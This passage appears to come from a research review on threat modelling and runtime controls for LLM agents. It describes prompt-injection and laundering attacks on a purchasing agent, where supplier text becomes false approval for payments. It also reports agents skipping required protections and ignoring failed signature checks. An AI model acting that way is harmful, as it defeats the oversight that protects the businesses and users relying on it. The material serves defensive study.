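STRIDE-GPT fully or partly identified two-thirds of the failures in the catalogue. A partial match is nearly as good as a full one for this question, because an analyst who has identified the core failure can look up the details.

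STRIDE-GPT did worst on accountability failures, where the attacker mainly wants to deny a transaction, even though repudiation is one of STRIDE's six categories. It did somewhat better on semantic manipulation, which has no obvious category. Both families are small, so the difference could easily be chance, but the results give no sign that STRIDE-GPT failed mainly where STRIDE lacks a category.

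### The threats closest to laundering and drift

Seven of the 48 threats resemble the failures in the purchasing agent. Three involve claims that nobody has properly checked:

- A merchant's text or a tool's result enters the agent's context and shapes the mandate.
- A component that should verify a payment approves it but leaves no proof that it checked anything.
- A payment carries unsigned "risk data", such as a false statement that the cardholder has passed an extra identity check, and the verifiers rely on it.

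The other four involve departures from the user's intent:

- The agent's system prompt loses influence as the context grows or the conversation slowly shifts.
- The user leaves out a limit, and the agent fills it in without asking.
- Several sub-agents take steps that are each valid but together authorise more than the user intended.
- A new release changes a sub-agent's prompt, so that it applies a looser rule than before.

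Aviv and colleagues combined two of these in a demonstration similar to the bank-account run. A user asks for one camera costing no more than $50. The merchant claims in its terms that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. A sub-agent is supposed to compare the proposed mandate with the user's request, but a recent release lets it accept differences that the context seems to justify. It accepts the merchant's explanation and raises no warning. Because there is no warning, the user approves the mandate, and the merchant charges $80 with every signature valid.

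Aviv and colleagues report the matches by family and not by threat, so their results don't show whether STRIDE-GPT found these seven. Four belong to semantic manipulation, and one each to authority spoofing, supply chain and state binding. Given the number of misses in each family, STRIDE-GPT could have missed all seven or none. If the misses were spread evenly within each family, the expected number would be

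4 × 4/10 + 1/9 + 4/13 + 3/9 ≈ 2.4

or about a third of the seven, the same as for the whole catalogue.

Results for each threat would still not answer the main question. None of the seven threats describes a summary that drops a caveat. The researchers also define each threat partly by the actor who initiates it, so the catalogue has no natural place for the backlog run, where nobody initiates a threat.

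### How much the result says about STRIDE

The catalogue gives MAESTRO an advantage because the researchers used MAESTRO to write it. STRIDE-GPT could have offset this by finding threats that the catalogue lacked, but all 124 scenarios matched at least one entry. This suggests that the catalogue was fairly complete, but the matching rule was loose. A scenario matched if it supported any entry, even if only in combination with other scenarios, so it could also have contained something the catalogue lacked.

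The human checks were also one-sided, because the researchers reviewed the 32 matches that GPT-5.5 proposed, changing one from full to partial, but didn't review its 16 verdicts of "no match". Two outside annotators, each with five years' experience in cybersecurity, judged whether each of those 16 threats was a valid threat to AP2 and different from the threats STRIDE-GPT had found. After resolving one disagreement, they accepted all 16. Their answers show that the misses matter if they are real, but the finding that STRIDE-GPT's 124 scenarios lacked these threats depends on GPT-5.5's judgment alone.

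The misses could also come from automation rather than from STRIDE, because researchers wrote one list with MAESTRO while a language model wrote the other with STRIDE. An automated MAESTRO analysis would have helped to separate these explanations. A tool for this exists, but Aviv and colleagues excluded it because it shares a framework with their catalogue, which was reasonable for testing whether the catalogue was complete. If the tool had also found about 32 of the 48 threats, there would be little reason to blame STRIDE for the misses.

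Language models seem to have their own weaknesses as STRIDE analysts. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested several of them on sorting known threats to 5G networks into the six categories. For eavesdropping on one interface, almost all the answers gave information disclosure but missed the spoofing and tampering that could follow. The harm in the bank-account run also comes several steps after the email, so a model that stops at the first consequence would probably miss it, though a trained analyst might not. The AP2 comparison used only one run for each deployment, so it can't show how much results vary between analysts.

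Listing a threat doesn't ensure that anyone will detect it. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner from their threat catalogue and tried it on their own test system. The scanner never detected the weakened system prompt in the one deployment where they tested for it, or the combination of individually valid steps in another, although both threats were in the catalogue.

### Sixteen frameworks, without STRIDE

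*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scores 16 frameworks against 193 threat items in nine categories. The frameworks include OWASP's material on agents (which incorporates MAESTRO), ATFAA, MITRE's database of attacks on AI systems and several US government policies. STRIDE is not among them, so the study can't directly show what STRIDE misses.

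Each framework received a score from 1 to 3 on each item. OWASP came first with 65.3% "coverage", which means a score of at least 2. The reported percentages imply these counts for OWASP:

| Score | Meaning | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal guidance | 67 |
| 2 | Moderate, indirect coverage | 98 |
| 3 | Direct and specific mitigation | 28 |

Most of the 65.3% is therefore indirect guidance. OWASP gives direct and specific mitigation for only 14.5% of the items.

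Nguyen and colleagues also state in their abstract that no framework covers the majority of any single category. This can't be true under the same definition of coverage, because OWASP covers nearly two-thirds of all the items, and a framework that covered at most half of every category would cover at most half of the total. The claim might be true if only scores of 3 counted as coverage. Or they may have misstated a different result, that no category's average score across all 16 frameworks reached 1.6.

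OWASP averaged 2.16 for identity and provenance, the highest score of any framework in any category. That category includes a threat very close to evidence laundering, in which a retrieval agent fetches a legal document with its source attached, a summariser strips out the citation, and a decision agent then uses the summary without being able to trace it. But each of the 193 items is a group of threats with a single score. The group containing the lost citation also covers shared database passwords, the cost of searches and changes in model versions, so OWASP could have earned its score on that group without any guidance about summaries.

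Goal drift has no score of its own either. One entry covers reasoning that gets worse in use because nobody monitors it, for example after a model update. This differs from the backlog run, where the agent's goal changed within a run. The entry also shares one score with 31 other threats about monitoring and metrics. The best average for the monitoring category was 1.83, from a framework by the EU's cybersecurity agency. A team can't tell from this average or the earlier one whether a framework would help it find evidence laundering or goal drift.

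The list of threats also put older frameworks at a disadvantage. A language model generated about 1,700 candidate threats, and a professional certified in agentic AI reviewed them. The researchers prompted the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI models, including in publications by NIST, the US standards institute. They then scored NIST's risk framework, together with one of those publications, on the resulting list. The combined coverage was 48.7%, partly because the researchers had chosen to leave out threats that the NIST documents already dealt with.

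STRIDE would be hard to score fairly in this way because it is a set of six questions for an analyst to ask about a particular system, whereas much of the material in the study is guidance that a reader can look up. STRIDE's text contains almost nothing about agents, so it would probably score 1 on nearly every item, even if good analysts could use it to find many of the threats.

Frameworks written for agents have gaps too. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) found that OWASP's guide for multi-agent systems covered hallucinated conclusions only partially, because it treated them as isolated events rather than errors that one agent passes to the next. A team using this guide instead of STRIDE could still miss a claim that gained credibility at each handoff.

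### Studies of people using STRIDE

Neither of the two main studies had people apply STRIDE and an agent-specific method to the same system. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) comes closer. It applies an adapted STRIDE to systems based on language models and labels the threats it finds with OWASP's categories where possible, but it doesn't compare what STRIDE and the OWASP categories would each have found alone.

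Older experiments on ordinary software show how such a comparison could work and what can go wrong. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) had one group apply per-element STRIDE to a home monitoring system and another apply per-interaction STRIDE. The researchers compared the reported threats with a list of correct answers. They measured how many threats each group produced and what share were correct, but not how many correct answers each group missed. For laundering and drift, the number missed matters most. An earlier study of students, described in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022), did measure it.

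The length of a threat list is a poor measure of how well an analysis finds real threats. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), a case study from the car industry, a team using STRIDE documented 27 threats and a team using an extended version called eSTRIDE documented 13. The researchers could confirm 12 of the first team's threats and all 13 of the second's. They couldn't assess the first team's other 15 because the descriptions lacked detail.

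### An experiment that would settle the question

A fair experiment needs a list of correct answers that doesn't come from any of the methods under test. The researchers could build the purchasing system, run it many times with honest and dishonest suppliers, and record what goes wrong. The list should also include ordinary weaknesses, such as a payment tool with too many permissions, so that analysts don't guess that the study is about summaries and goals.

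Analysts who had not seen the runs would then receive the design documents and work alone for the same length of time. The researchers would assign them at random to one of five groups:

1. **No method:** they answer the question "what can go wrong?"
2. **STRIDE:** they apply the usual six categories.
3. **STRIDE with an integrity question:** they also ask what check justifies any output with more authority than its least trusted input.
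4. **MAESTRO:** they use its layers and lists of threats.
5. **STPA:** they use the hazard analysis from safety engineering.

Each group would train on a different system, with no examples of laundering or drift beyond those in the method's own materials. Half of each group should receive a finished diagram that shows the summariser separately, and the other half draw their own. If analysts found the lost attribution only with the finished diagram, the main problem would be how they draw agent systems, whichever method they use.

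Two assessors would score the findings without knowing which method produced them. Someone else would first remove terms such as "tampering" and "layer 3" that could reveal the method. To be credited with finding the fault in the bank-account run, an analyst would have to recognise that a summary can turn the supplier's claim into an approval and that the payment step would act on it, so "someone could tamper with memory" shouldn't count. The assessors should also record false alarms, since a long enough list will include some correct answers by luck.

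The results could distinguish between the three views:

| Result | View it would support |
|---|---|
| The MAESTRO group finds both failures much more often than either STRIDE group | Agents need threat categories that STRIDE does not have |
| Either STRIDE group finds laundering as often as the MAESTRO group | Existing security concepts cover laundering |
| Only the STPA group regularly finds the backlog run | Drift is better treated as a design or reliability fault |
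| The group with no method does as well as the others | None of the three; the analyst's knowledge matters more than the checklist |

The second result would require no change to the method if the plain STRIDE group did well. If only the group with the extra question did well, analysts would need to learn that question as well as the six categories.

The experiment would need many more people than the case study in the car industry, which had one team per method. Suppose that 30% of analysts would find the lost attribution with STRIDE and 60% with MAESTRO. With p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.6 and their average p = 0.45, the number of analysts needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level is

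n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)² ≈ 42

The experiment would need 210 analysts for all five groups, or 84 for a first version with only STRIDE and MAESTRO. If the researchers also split each group by diagram type, they would need more analysts to compare the halves reliably.

Finally, the researchers should add each analyst's recommended controls to the purchasing system and repeat the runs that failed. An analyst might identify the lost attribution but recommend a checksum on the summary, which would not stop the agent from paying the supplier.

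## Which controls reduce laundering and drift, and at what cost

A control for evidence laundering has to stop a claim from gaining authority when a model rewrites it. A control for goal drift has to detect when an agent's actions no longer fit its instructions, even if each action looks reasonable. The controls with the strongest test results are ordinary programs that check for the required evidence just before an action takes effect, and block the action if the evidence is missing. They aren't meant to improve the model's judgment. Most tests involve attackers or staged failures, so there is much less evidence about unprovoked drift.

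### Why changing the wording is unreliable

The simplest repair is to tell the model that approves actions not to trust unverified claims. Hu instructed six open-weight monitors to accept an authorisation only if someone had verified it, and to refuse or escalate if someone had merely asserted it. The status-loss effect (the rise in approvals when a caveat disappears) vanished on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, but grew on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B began to refuse many safe requests that came with a verified authorisation. A company would therefore have to test the instruction on its own model, and again whenever it changed models.

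Telling the summariser to preserve the source and status of each claim removed nearly all of the effect for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, but only part of it for the Qwen models. The less successful summaries again moved the caveat to the end.

Another fix is to put the tag back after a summary has dropped it. Hu did this at the end of the full pipeline, and approval of the 40 risky actions fell by only 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the monitor. Only 15 of the notes had lost the caveat's wording, and on those, approval fell by 15 to 27 points, to between 41% and 69%. The monitors had approved at most 8% when they read the original marked notes.

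The position of the restored tag seems to matter. Four of the 15 notes still contained a claim of authorisation, so the tag could go either beside the claim or at the end of the note:

| Monitor | Approval without the tag | Tag at the end | Tag beside the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 63% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 99% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 45% | 25% |

Four notes are too few for reliable percentages, but even the better position left many risky approvals. A program that can restore the right tag must already have the claim's status stored outside the note, so it could give that status directly to the payment step instead.

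The status needs to be stored where the summariser can't edit it, because putting it in a structured format such as JSON doesn't reliably help if a model still has to copy it. Hu had two summarisers rewrite the same information as prose and as a JSON field. Llama-3.1-8B kept the status attached to the claim in every prose version but in only 10% of the JSON versions. Qwen2.5-7B did better with JSON, keeping the status in 85–88% of those versions and 20–25% of the prose ones.

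### Keeping verification status outside the text

Hu recommends storing the status as structured data attached to the specific claim and having the monitor read it directly, but did not build or test such a system. In the purchasing system, it could work as follows:

1. The supplier's email arrives. A model may pick out the claim that finance has approved the new account, but the harness creates a record for that claim, C-17, and fills in its source and status. The status is "unverified".
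2. The agent's notes mention the approval and refer to C-17.
3. The summariser drops "according to the supplier". C-17 doesn't change, because the summariser has no permission to edit it.
4. The agent tries to pay. The payment tool doesn't accept a sentence as proof of approval and requires the number of an approval record. The agent gives C-17, the tool finds that the claim is unverified, and the payment stops.
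5. The harness asks finance about the account. An employee calls the supplier on a number already on file and enters an approval, which creates C-18.
6. The payment tool compares the supplier and account number in C-18 with those in the payment, and pays only if they match.

The two records would differ in almost every field except the subject of the claim:

| Field | C-17 | C-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Finance has approved the new account | Finance has approved the new account |
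| Who asserted it | The supplier | A named employee in finance |
| Status | Unverified | Verified |
| Check | None | Call to the number on file |
| Scope | Not established | One supplier and one account number |
| Expiry | Not applicable | A date set by finance |

A later summary saying that finance had approved all of this supplier's account changes would not affect the payment tool either, because C-18 covers only one account. If the supplier's claim were true, the payment would be delayed until finance confirmed it.

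This arrangement avoids much of the difficulty with integrity labels, where a single supplier's email can lower the label on everything the agent writes afterwards. The payment tool needs one trustworthy record, whatever the label on the agent's prose, so the company could still pay its other invoices. The tool would have to check the amount against the invoice in the same way, or the amount could be wrong.

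For this control to work, tools and memory need to record whether each statement is a report or an approval. The email tool should return "the supplier stated that finance has approved the account" as a report, and only the finance department's own form should be able to create an approval. Memory should preserve these types so that rewriting a report cannot turn it into an approval. The tool classes that Romanchuk and Bondar propose could help assign the initial type, if the system applies them to individual statements rather than to a tool's whole output.

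Two other designs tie authority to a claim's history. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) binds a memory's authority to its origin and offers machine-checked guarantees. Under such a rule, a note that began as a supplier's email would keep the supplier's authority however often the agent rewrote it. A machine-checked proof can show that the rule holds in the system as modelled, but not that the harness recorded the right origin.

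*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) uses two graphs to compare what led to an action with what authorises it. In the bank-account run, the payment traces back through the summary to the supplier, but its authorisation has to start with finance. This mismatch would give the system a reason to stop the payment, even though the summary reads well.

These designs all suit actions whose requirements somebody can write down in advance. They would help less with an agent that writes research reports, because a model has to decide which record supports each sentence and could cite a verified record for a claim that the record doesn't support. The payment tool can detect such a mistake by comparing account numbers, but there is no equally simple check for prose.

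### A gate that checks evidence before each action

The closest tested system is ARGUS, from *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026). It is designed for agents that meet a failure halfway through a task. For example, an agent that has to scan a file before uploading it may find that the scanner is unavailable. It might then look for another scanner or upload the file unscanned. An attacker could cause the failure without sending the agent any instruction.

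ARGUS stores the requirements for each sensitive action in contracts that the agent can't change. Evidence that a requirement has been met is tied to specific details, which for an upload are the person or agent responsible, the file's location, its exact contents and its destination. If the file changes after it is scanned, the scan no longer counts. A call to the scanner counts as evidence only if the scan succeeds. Just before the upload, a gate checks the evidence again and blocks the upload if anything is missing.

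Ma and colleagues tested four models on 12 tasks involving files, uploads and databases, with and without failures in the protective service. They ran each task without a defence, with a gate that only blocked, and with a gate that also told the agent how to meet the requirement. Of the 864 runs, 576 used a gate. They observed 97 cases of lost protection, all in runs without a gate.

A correctly built gate should produce no such cases, so the result mainly shows that this one worked on the actions it covered. The gate would not stop an agent that reached the same database through a tool outside it. The contracts also have to be correct, since a payment gate with no rule about changed accounts would not block the bank-account run.

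The same approach can handle expired authority. In Kwon's test of memory products, an agent kept granting access because its memory still described Alice as an administrator. A gate could have looked up her current role at each request. With such checks, ARGUS rejected all 112 operations that relied on outdated authority in a set of 448 scripted cases, some of which involved payments.

### What a signature cannot do

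A compromised system can sign a false approval, as in the case Li and Xia describe. It can also leave out an inconvenient record or give different accounts to different recipients, all with valid signatures. Li and Xia therefore ask for grounds to trust a record beyond the producer's own signature, and for stronger grounds when more depends on the record. These could be evidence from an independent source, a way to challenge the record that preserves conflicting accounts, or an assessment that states what the assessor examined and assumed.

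In the purchasing system, the agent's server should not hold the key that signs finance approvals, or an intruder on that server could approve any account. If finance's computers were compromised, a separate key would not help, and the company would need to check the account against another source, such as the bank's record of who owns it. Li and Xia also propose a common format in which each party adds its own signed statements without overwriting anyone else's. They have not built a prototype, so the benefits and costs are unknown.

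A second limit of signatures is that an agent may ignore the result of checking one. Ma and colleagues ran another 1,296 tests in which protective services failed in different ways, and in some of these the agent could verify signed evidence about what had happened. In 68 runs, the signature-checking tool correctly gave a negative result, but the agent took the unprotected action anyway. The researchers don't report how many runs received a negative result, so the rate at which agents ignored one is unknown.

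Signed evidence helped DeepSeek Flash but not GPT-4o mini. When the failed service reported an unknown status, the number of DeepSeek Flash runs that lost protection after the failure fell from 6 of 36 to none with signed evidence. For GPT-4o mini, the number was 12 of 36 without signed evidence and 13 of 34 with it. The result of a signature check should therefore go to a program that can stop the action, not only to the model.

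There is little evidence about how well signed records work in agents generally. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found few reports of tamper-protected records. None of the benchmarks it catalogues tests the complete chain from an original source, through the agent's tools and memory, to the final action.

### Finding the document behind an answer

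A program can't check a free-text claim by comparing account numbers. Guo tested three ways to catch answers that cite a genuine document for a false claim. The first was a filter based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Crude false documents scored between 23 and 183, compared with 10.3 for clean text, and were easy to remove. Those that another model had written in an ordinary encyclopaedic style scored 12.2, within the normal range.

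The second method asked a separate language model whether each cited document supported the claim beside it. This caught most laundered citations but also rejected 59% of legitimate ones. Many of the mistakes involved sentences that only named a source and made no factual claim to check.

Guo's own defence uses the influence gap described earlier, which comes from removing each document in turn. It raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a threshold set on clean answers. The system then removes the most influential document and answers again. The results on the main test model were:

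| Attack | Laundered answers caught | False alarms | Laundering before | Laundering after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single false sentence | 33% | 11% | 6% | 4% |
| An explicit instruction about what to cite | 77% | 6% | 13% | 3% |
| The main version | 46% | 15% | 13% | 7% |

The defence didn't reduce accuracy on clean questions, which was only 46% without it. When it raised an alarm and answered again, it recovered the correct answer about 40% of the time.

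The defence caught six of the 13 laundered answers in the main attack, or 46%. In the other seven, the cited document was also the most influential one, so the defence had nothing to detect. The figure therefore reflects a limit of the method more than poor detection. Wang and colleagues' distinction between evidence that influences a decision and evidence that supports it explains the misses, because a document can shape an answer without containing any reason to believe it. Catching those seven answers would also require a check for support, but the one Guo tried raised far too many false alarms.

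How well the defence works also depends on the model. On Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, which cite sources often, clean answers frequently cited a document that had little influence on the answer. A threshold high enough to accept those answers missed all the laundering, while a threshold of zero produced false-alarm rates of 28% to 45% on models of this kind.

An attacker who knew about the defence could also do better. Without the defence, the adapted attack raised laundering from 13% to 21%. The defence reduced this only to 12%, almost as high as the original attack's rate with no defence.

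The full method runs the model again for each document, so three documents take four runs instead of one. If the purchasing agent had 100 emails and notes in its context, tracing one sentence would take 101 runs. A company might accept that for a large payment, but probably not for every line of a summary.

### Comparing actions with a stored purpose

To detect drift, a system can keep a description of the agent's purpose outside the run and compare the agent's behaviour with it. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) calls this description an Intent Profile and builds it from the organisation's policies, the responsibilities of the agent's role and the developer's configuration. If these conflict, they take priority in that order. The profile covers the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tool use and data use, and when it must refuse or ask for help.

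Let P be the profile, aₜ the agent's action at step t, and hₜ the context at that point. C(aₜ, hₜ, P) is 1 if the action is consistent with the profile and 0 if it isn't. A run τ then shows "Intent Drift" if at least one action is inconsistent:

Drift(τ, P) ⇔ there is a step t with C(aₜ, hₜ, P) = 0

This is broader than goal drift because a single bad action counts, whether the agent changed gradually or an attacker redirected it in one step. A request outside the profile doesn't count by itself, because the agent may refuse it. A permitted tool call can still count if it serves the wrong purpose, which ordinary permission checks don't cover.

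Copty and colleagues first tested whether the profile helps a model classify requests. They used 887 examples for 35 agents, divided into legitimate requests, innocent requests outside the agent's role, deliberate misuse and attacks. The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 45% with the raw configuration to 79% with the profile. About half of the improvement came from innocent requests outside the agent's role, where the score rose from 8% to 76%. A language model wrote the examples, but the researchers had decided each one's correct label beforehand.

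They also applied the profile to more than 10,000 completed runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents that use tools. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one.

| Detector | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| With the Intent Profile | 0.949 | 5.1% |
| AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor | 0.909 | 9.1% |
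| With the raw agent configuration | 0.897 | 10.3% |
| With no information about the agent | 0.843 | 15.7% |

The false-alarm rate depends on the threshold a company chooses for its alarms, so a 5% error rate on pairs does not imply a 5% false-alarm rate. As a rough illustration, suppose the scores for good and bad runs follow normal distributions with the same spread. If the company allowed false alarms on 1% of good runs, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.949 would catch about 49% of the bad ones, and AlignmentCheck, at 0.909, would catch about 33%. Real scores may be distributed differently, but a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many failures at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

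This detector also examines a run only after it has finished, which is too late to stop a payment. To intervene earlier, Copty and colleagues used the profile to rewrite or block input before the agent saw it. This protected the agent in 85% of cases, compared with 78% for DataFilter, which removes planted instructions guided only by the current request.

### Proposals that still need tests

*The Agentic Kill Chain*, by Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, describes a hypothetical scenario called the Poisoned Concierge, in which a malicious email leads, through three cooperating agents in a travel assistant, to an irreversible payment. The paper proposes three kinds of defence but leaves testing to later work.

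The first control is context auditing, in which the system records where each part of the context came from and looks for anomalies, such as an instruction in a channel that should contain only data. Piccardo and colleagues cite SHIELD, the set of defences that accompanies ATFAA, because its segmentation and logging components could preserve this information. Neither their paper nor the ATFAA paper tested SHIELD. A search for hidden instructions would find nothing in the supplier's email, which contains only a false statement. A record of the email's source would help only if the payment step had to check it.

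The second control is intent verification, in which an agent must justify a risky action before taking it. The purchasing agent would probably justify the payment by citing finance's approval, and a reviewer who read the same summary would accept that. In the backlog run, the agent could truthfully explain that the payment would clear an open invoice. Intent verification would therefore work only if the reviewer compared the justification with the original instruction and the source of each claim.

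In a stricter version, the agent writes a complete plan, a person or program approves it, and other software carries it out exactly. If the plan required confirmation of every changed account, the agent couldn't skip the check at invoice 300. But it also couldn't adapt to an invoice in a form the plan didn't cover.

The third control is a circuit breaker, a fixed limit that applies whatever the agent's reasons. For the purchasing agent, this could be a maximum payment or a waiting period before the first payment to a new account. A waiting period would delay the wrong payment in both runs, giving finance time to notice it. A maximum would limit the loss, but a supplier could stay below it.

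Piccardo and colleagues describe circuit breakers with a formula from earlier work, in which the agent's policy π has to satisfy

maximise E[reward] subject to E[risk(π)] ≤ τ

where E is an average and τ here is a risk budget. They present this as a hard bound on damage, but it limits only the average. Suppose one payment in 1,000 loses $500,000 and the others lose nothing. The average loss is $500 per payment, so the policy would satisfy a budget of $1,000 despite the occasional huge loss. A company that wants a hard limit has to apply it to each payment or to the total over a period.

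### Whether checks built for attackers catch unprompted drift

Some of these checks look for signs of an attacker, such as planted instructions or a suspicious source. They would miss the backlog run, which contains neither. Checks on the action itself are more likely to catch it, because a payment without confirmation from finance breaks the rule whether the agent was deceived or had stopped checking.

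Ma and colleagues provide some support for this. In an earlier part of their study, seven models working without a gate skipped a required protection in 84 of 251 runs with no staged failure. The later test of the gates also included runs without failures, and none of the guarded runs lost protection. This shows that a gate can enforce a requirement that an agent neglects. But an agent that ignores a requirement from the start hasn't drifted, so the results don't show that a gate can detect a gradual change of goal.

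A detector using an Intent Profile could also catch the skipped checks in the backlog run if the profile stated the supplier rule clearly and the detector could see which accounts had changed. In the bank-account run, however, the detector would read the same context as the agent, including the words "approved by finance", and might judge the payment consistent with the profile. A drift check that relies on laundered notes can repeat their mistake, so it would need access to the original records.

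Omissions are harder to detect. Copty and colleagues' definition judges only the actions an agent takes, so a run with no actions always satisfies it. If the purchasing agent stopped questioning unusual orders, there would be no bad action to detect. The same problem arises with the stock-trading agents that failed to sell unsuitable shares after their goal changed. A company could instead count how often the agent performs each duty and investigate if the number falls, for example if the agent has questioned no orders in the last 200 invoices. The company would have to list those duties beforehand, and a fall could also mean that there were no unusual orders to question.

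Copty and colleagues assume an adversary who tries to cause the drift, and AgentDojo tests responses to attacks. Copty and colleagues also include innocent requests outside an agent's role, but in those cases a user changes the agent's direction. The detection rates above therefore don't apply to an agent that loses track of its goal after several hundred ordinary steps.

The evidence is better for the firmer instructions that Arike and colleagues tried in their stock-trading experiments. These worked well against pressure but less well after the agent had been given a temporary goal. They are worth writing because they take almost no effort, but a company shouldn't rely on them to protect payments.

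### What the controls cost

A small false-alarm rate can become a large one over a long run. If a check wrongly stops a harmless step with probability f, and the errors are independent, the chance that it stops a clean run of n steps at least once is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| False alarms per step | Clean runs of 20 steps stopped | Clean runs of 100 steps stopped | Clean runs of 400 steps stopped |
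|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 64% | 99% | Nearly all |

The check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per step to stop no more than 5% of clean 100-step runs. In practice, errors are likely to cluster, since a check that wrongly flags one supplier's wording will probably flag all of that supplier's invoices. Fewer runs would then stop, but some would stop repeatedly.

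Checking fewer steps is a more practical way to reduce false alarms. If only five of the 100 steps pay into a new or changed account, and the company checks only those, a 1% error rate stops about 5% of clean runs. The checks would miss any problems in the other 95 steps, so this works best if serious harm can happen only at a few known points.

Even an accurate check may produce mostly false alarms if real failures are rare. Suppose one payment in 1,000 is wrong, and a check catches 90% of wrong payments but also flags 1% of correct ones. In 1,000 payments, it would produce on average 0.9 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so only about one alarm in 12 would be correct. Staff may then start to approve flagged payments without looking, and the check would stop few wrong payments despite its 90% detection rate.

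How much an alarm disrupts a task also depends on what happens next. When protective services failed in Ma and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with a gate that only blocked, and 21 of 33 with a gate that also explained how to proceed safely. DeepSeek Flash completed 28 of 36 with full protection under the blocking gate and all 35 under the explaining gate. The improvement was smaller for Qwen Plus, and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed nearly perfectly with blocking alone. An alarm in Guo's system is less disruptive, because the model only has to answer again.

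Completion rates can also exaggerate how much useful work a defence prevents. Without a gate, Qwen Plus completed 30 of 36 tasks when services failed, but only seven of them with the required protection. A company that counted all 30 as successes would blame the gate for preventing work that the agent should never have finished without that protection.

*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) found that training a model to resist attacks can leave agents less able to complete tasks with several steps. A gate around the payment tool doesn't change the model, so it shouldn't make the agent worse at reading invoices or writing to suppliers.

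Someone has to write the gate's rules and keep them up to date, and finance has to answer its requests. If five of 400 invoices involve a changed account, a clerk could properly confirm those five by phone. If the company required confirmation for every invoice, the clerk would have 400 calls to make, and the agent would offer little advantage over having the clerk process the invoices.
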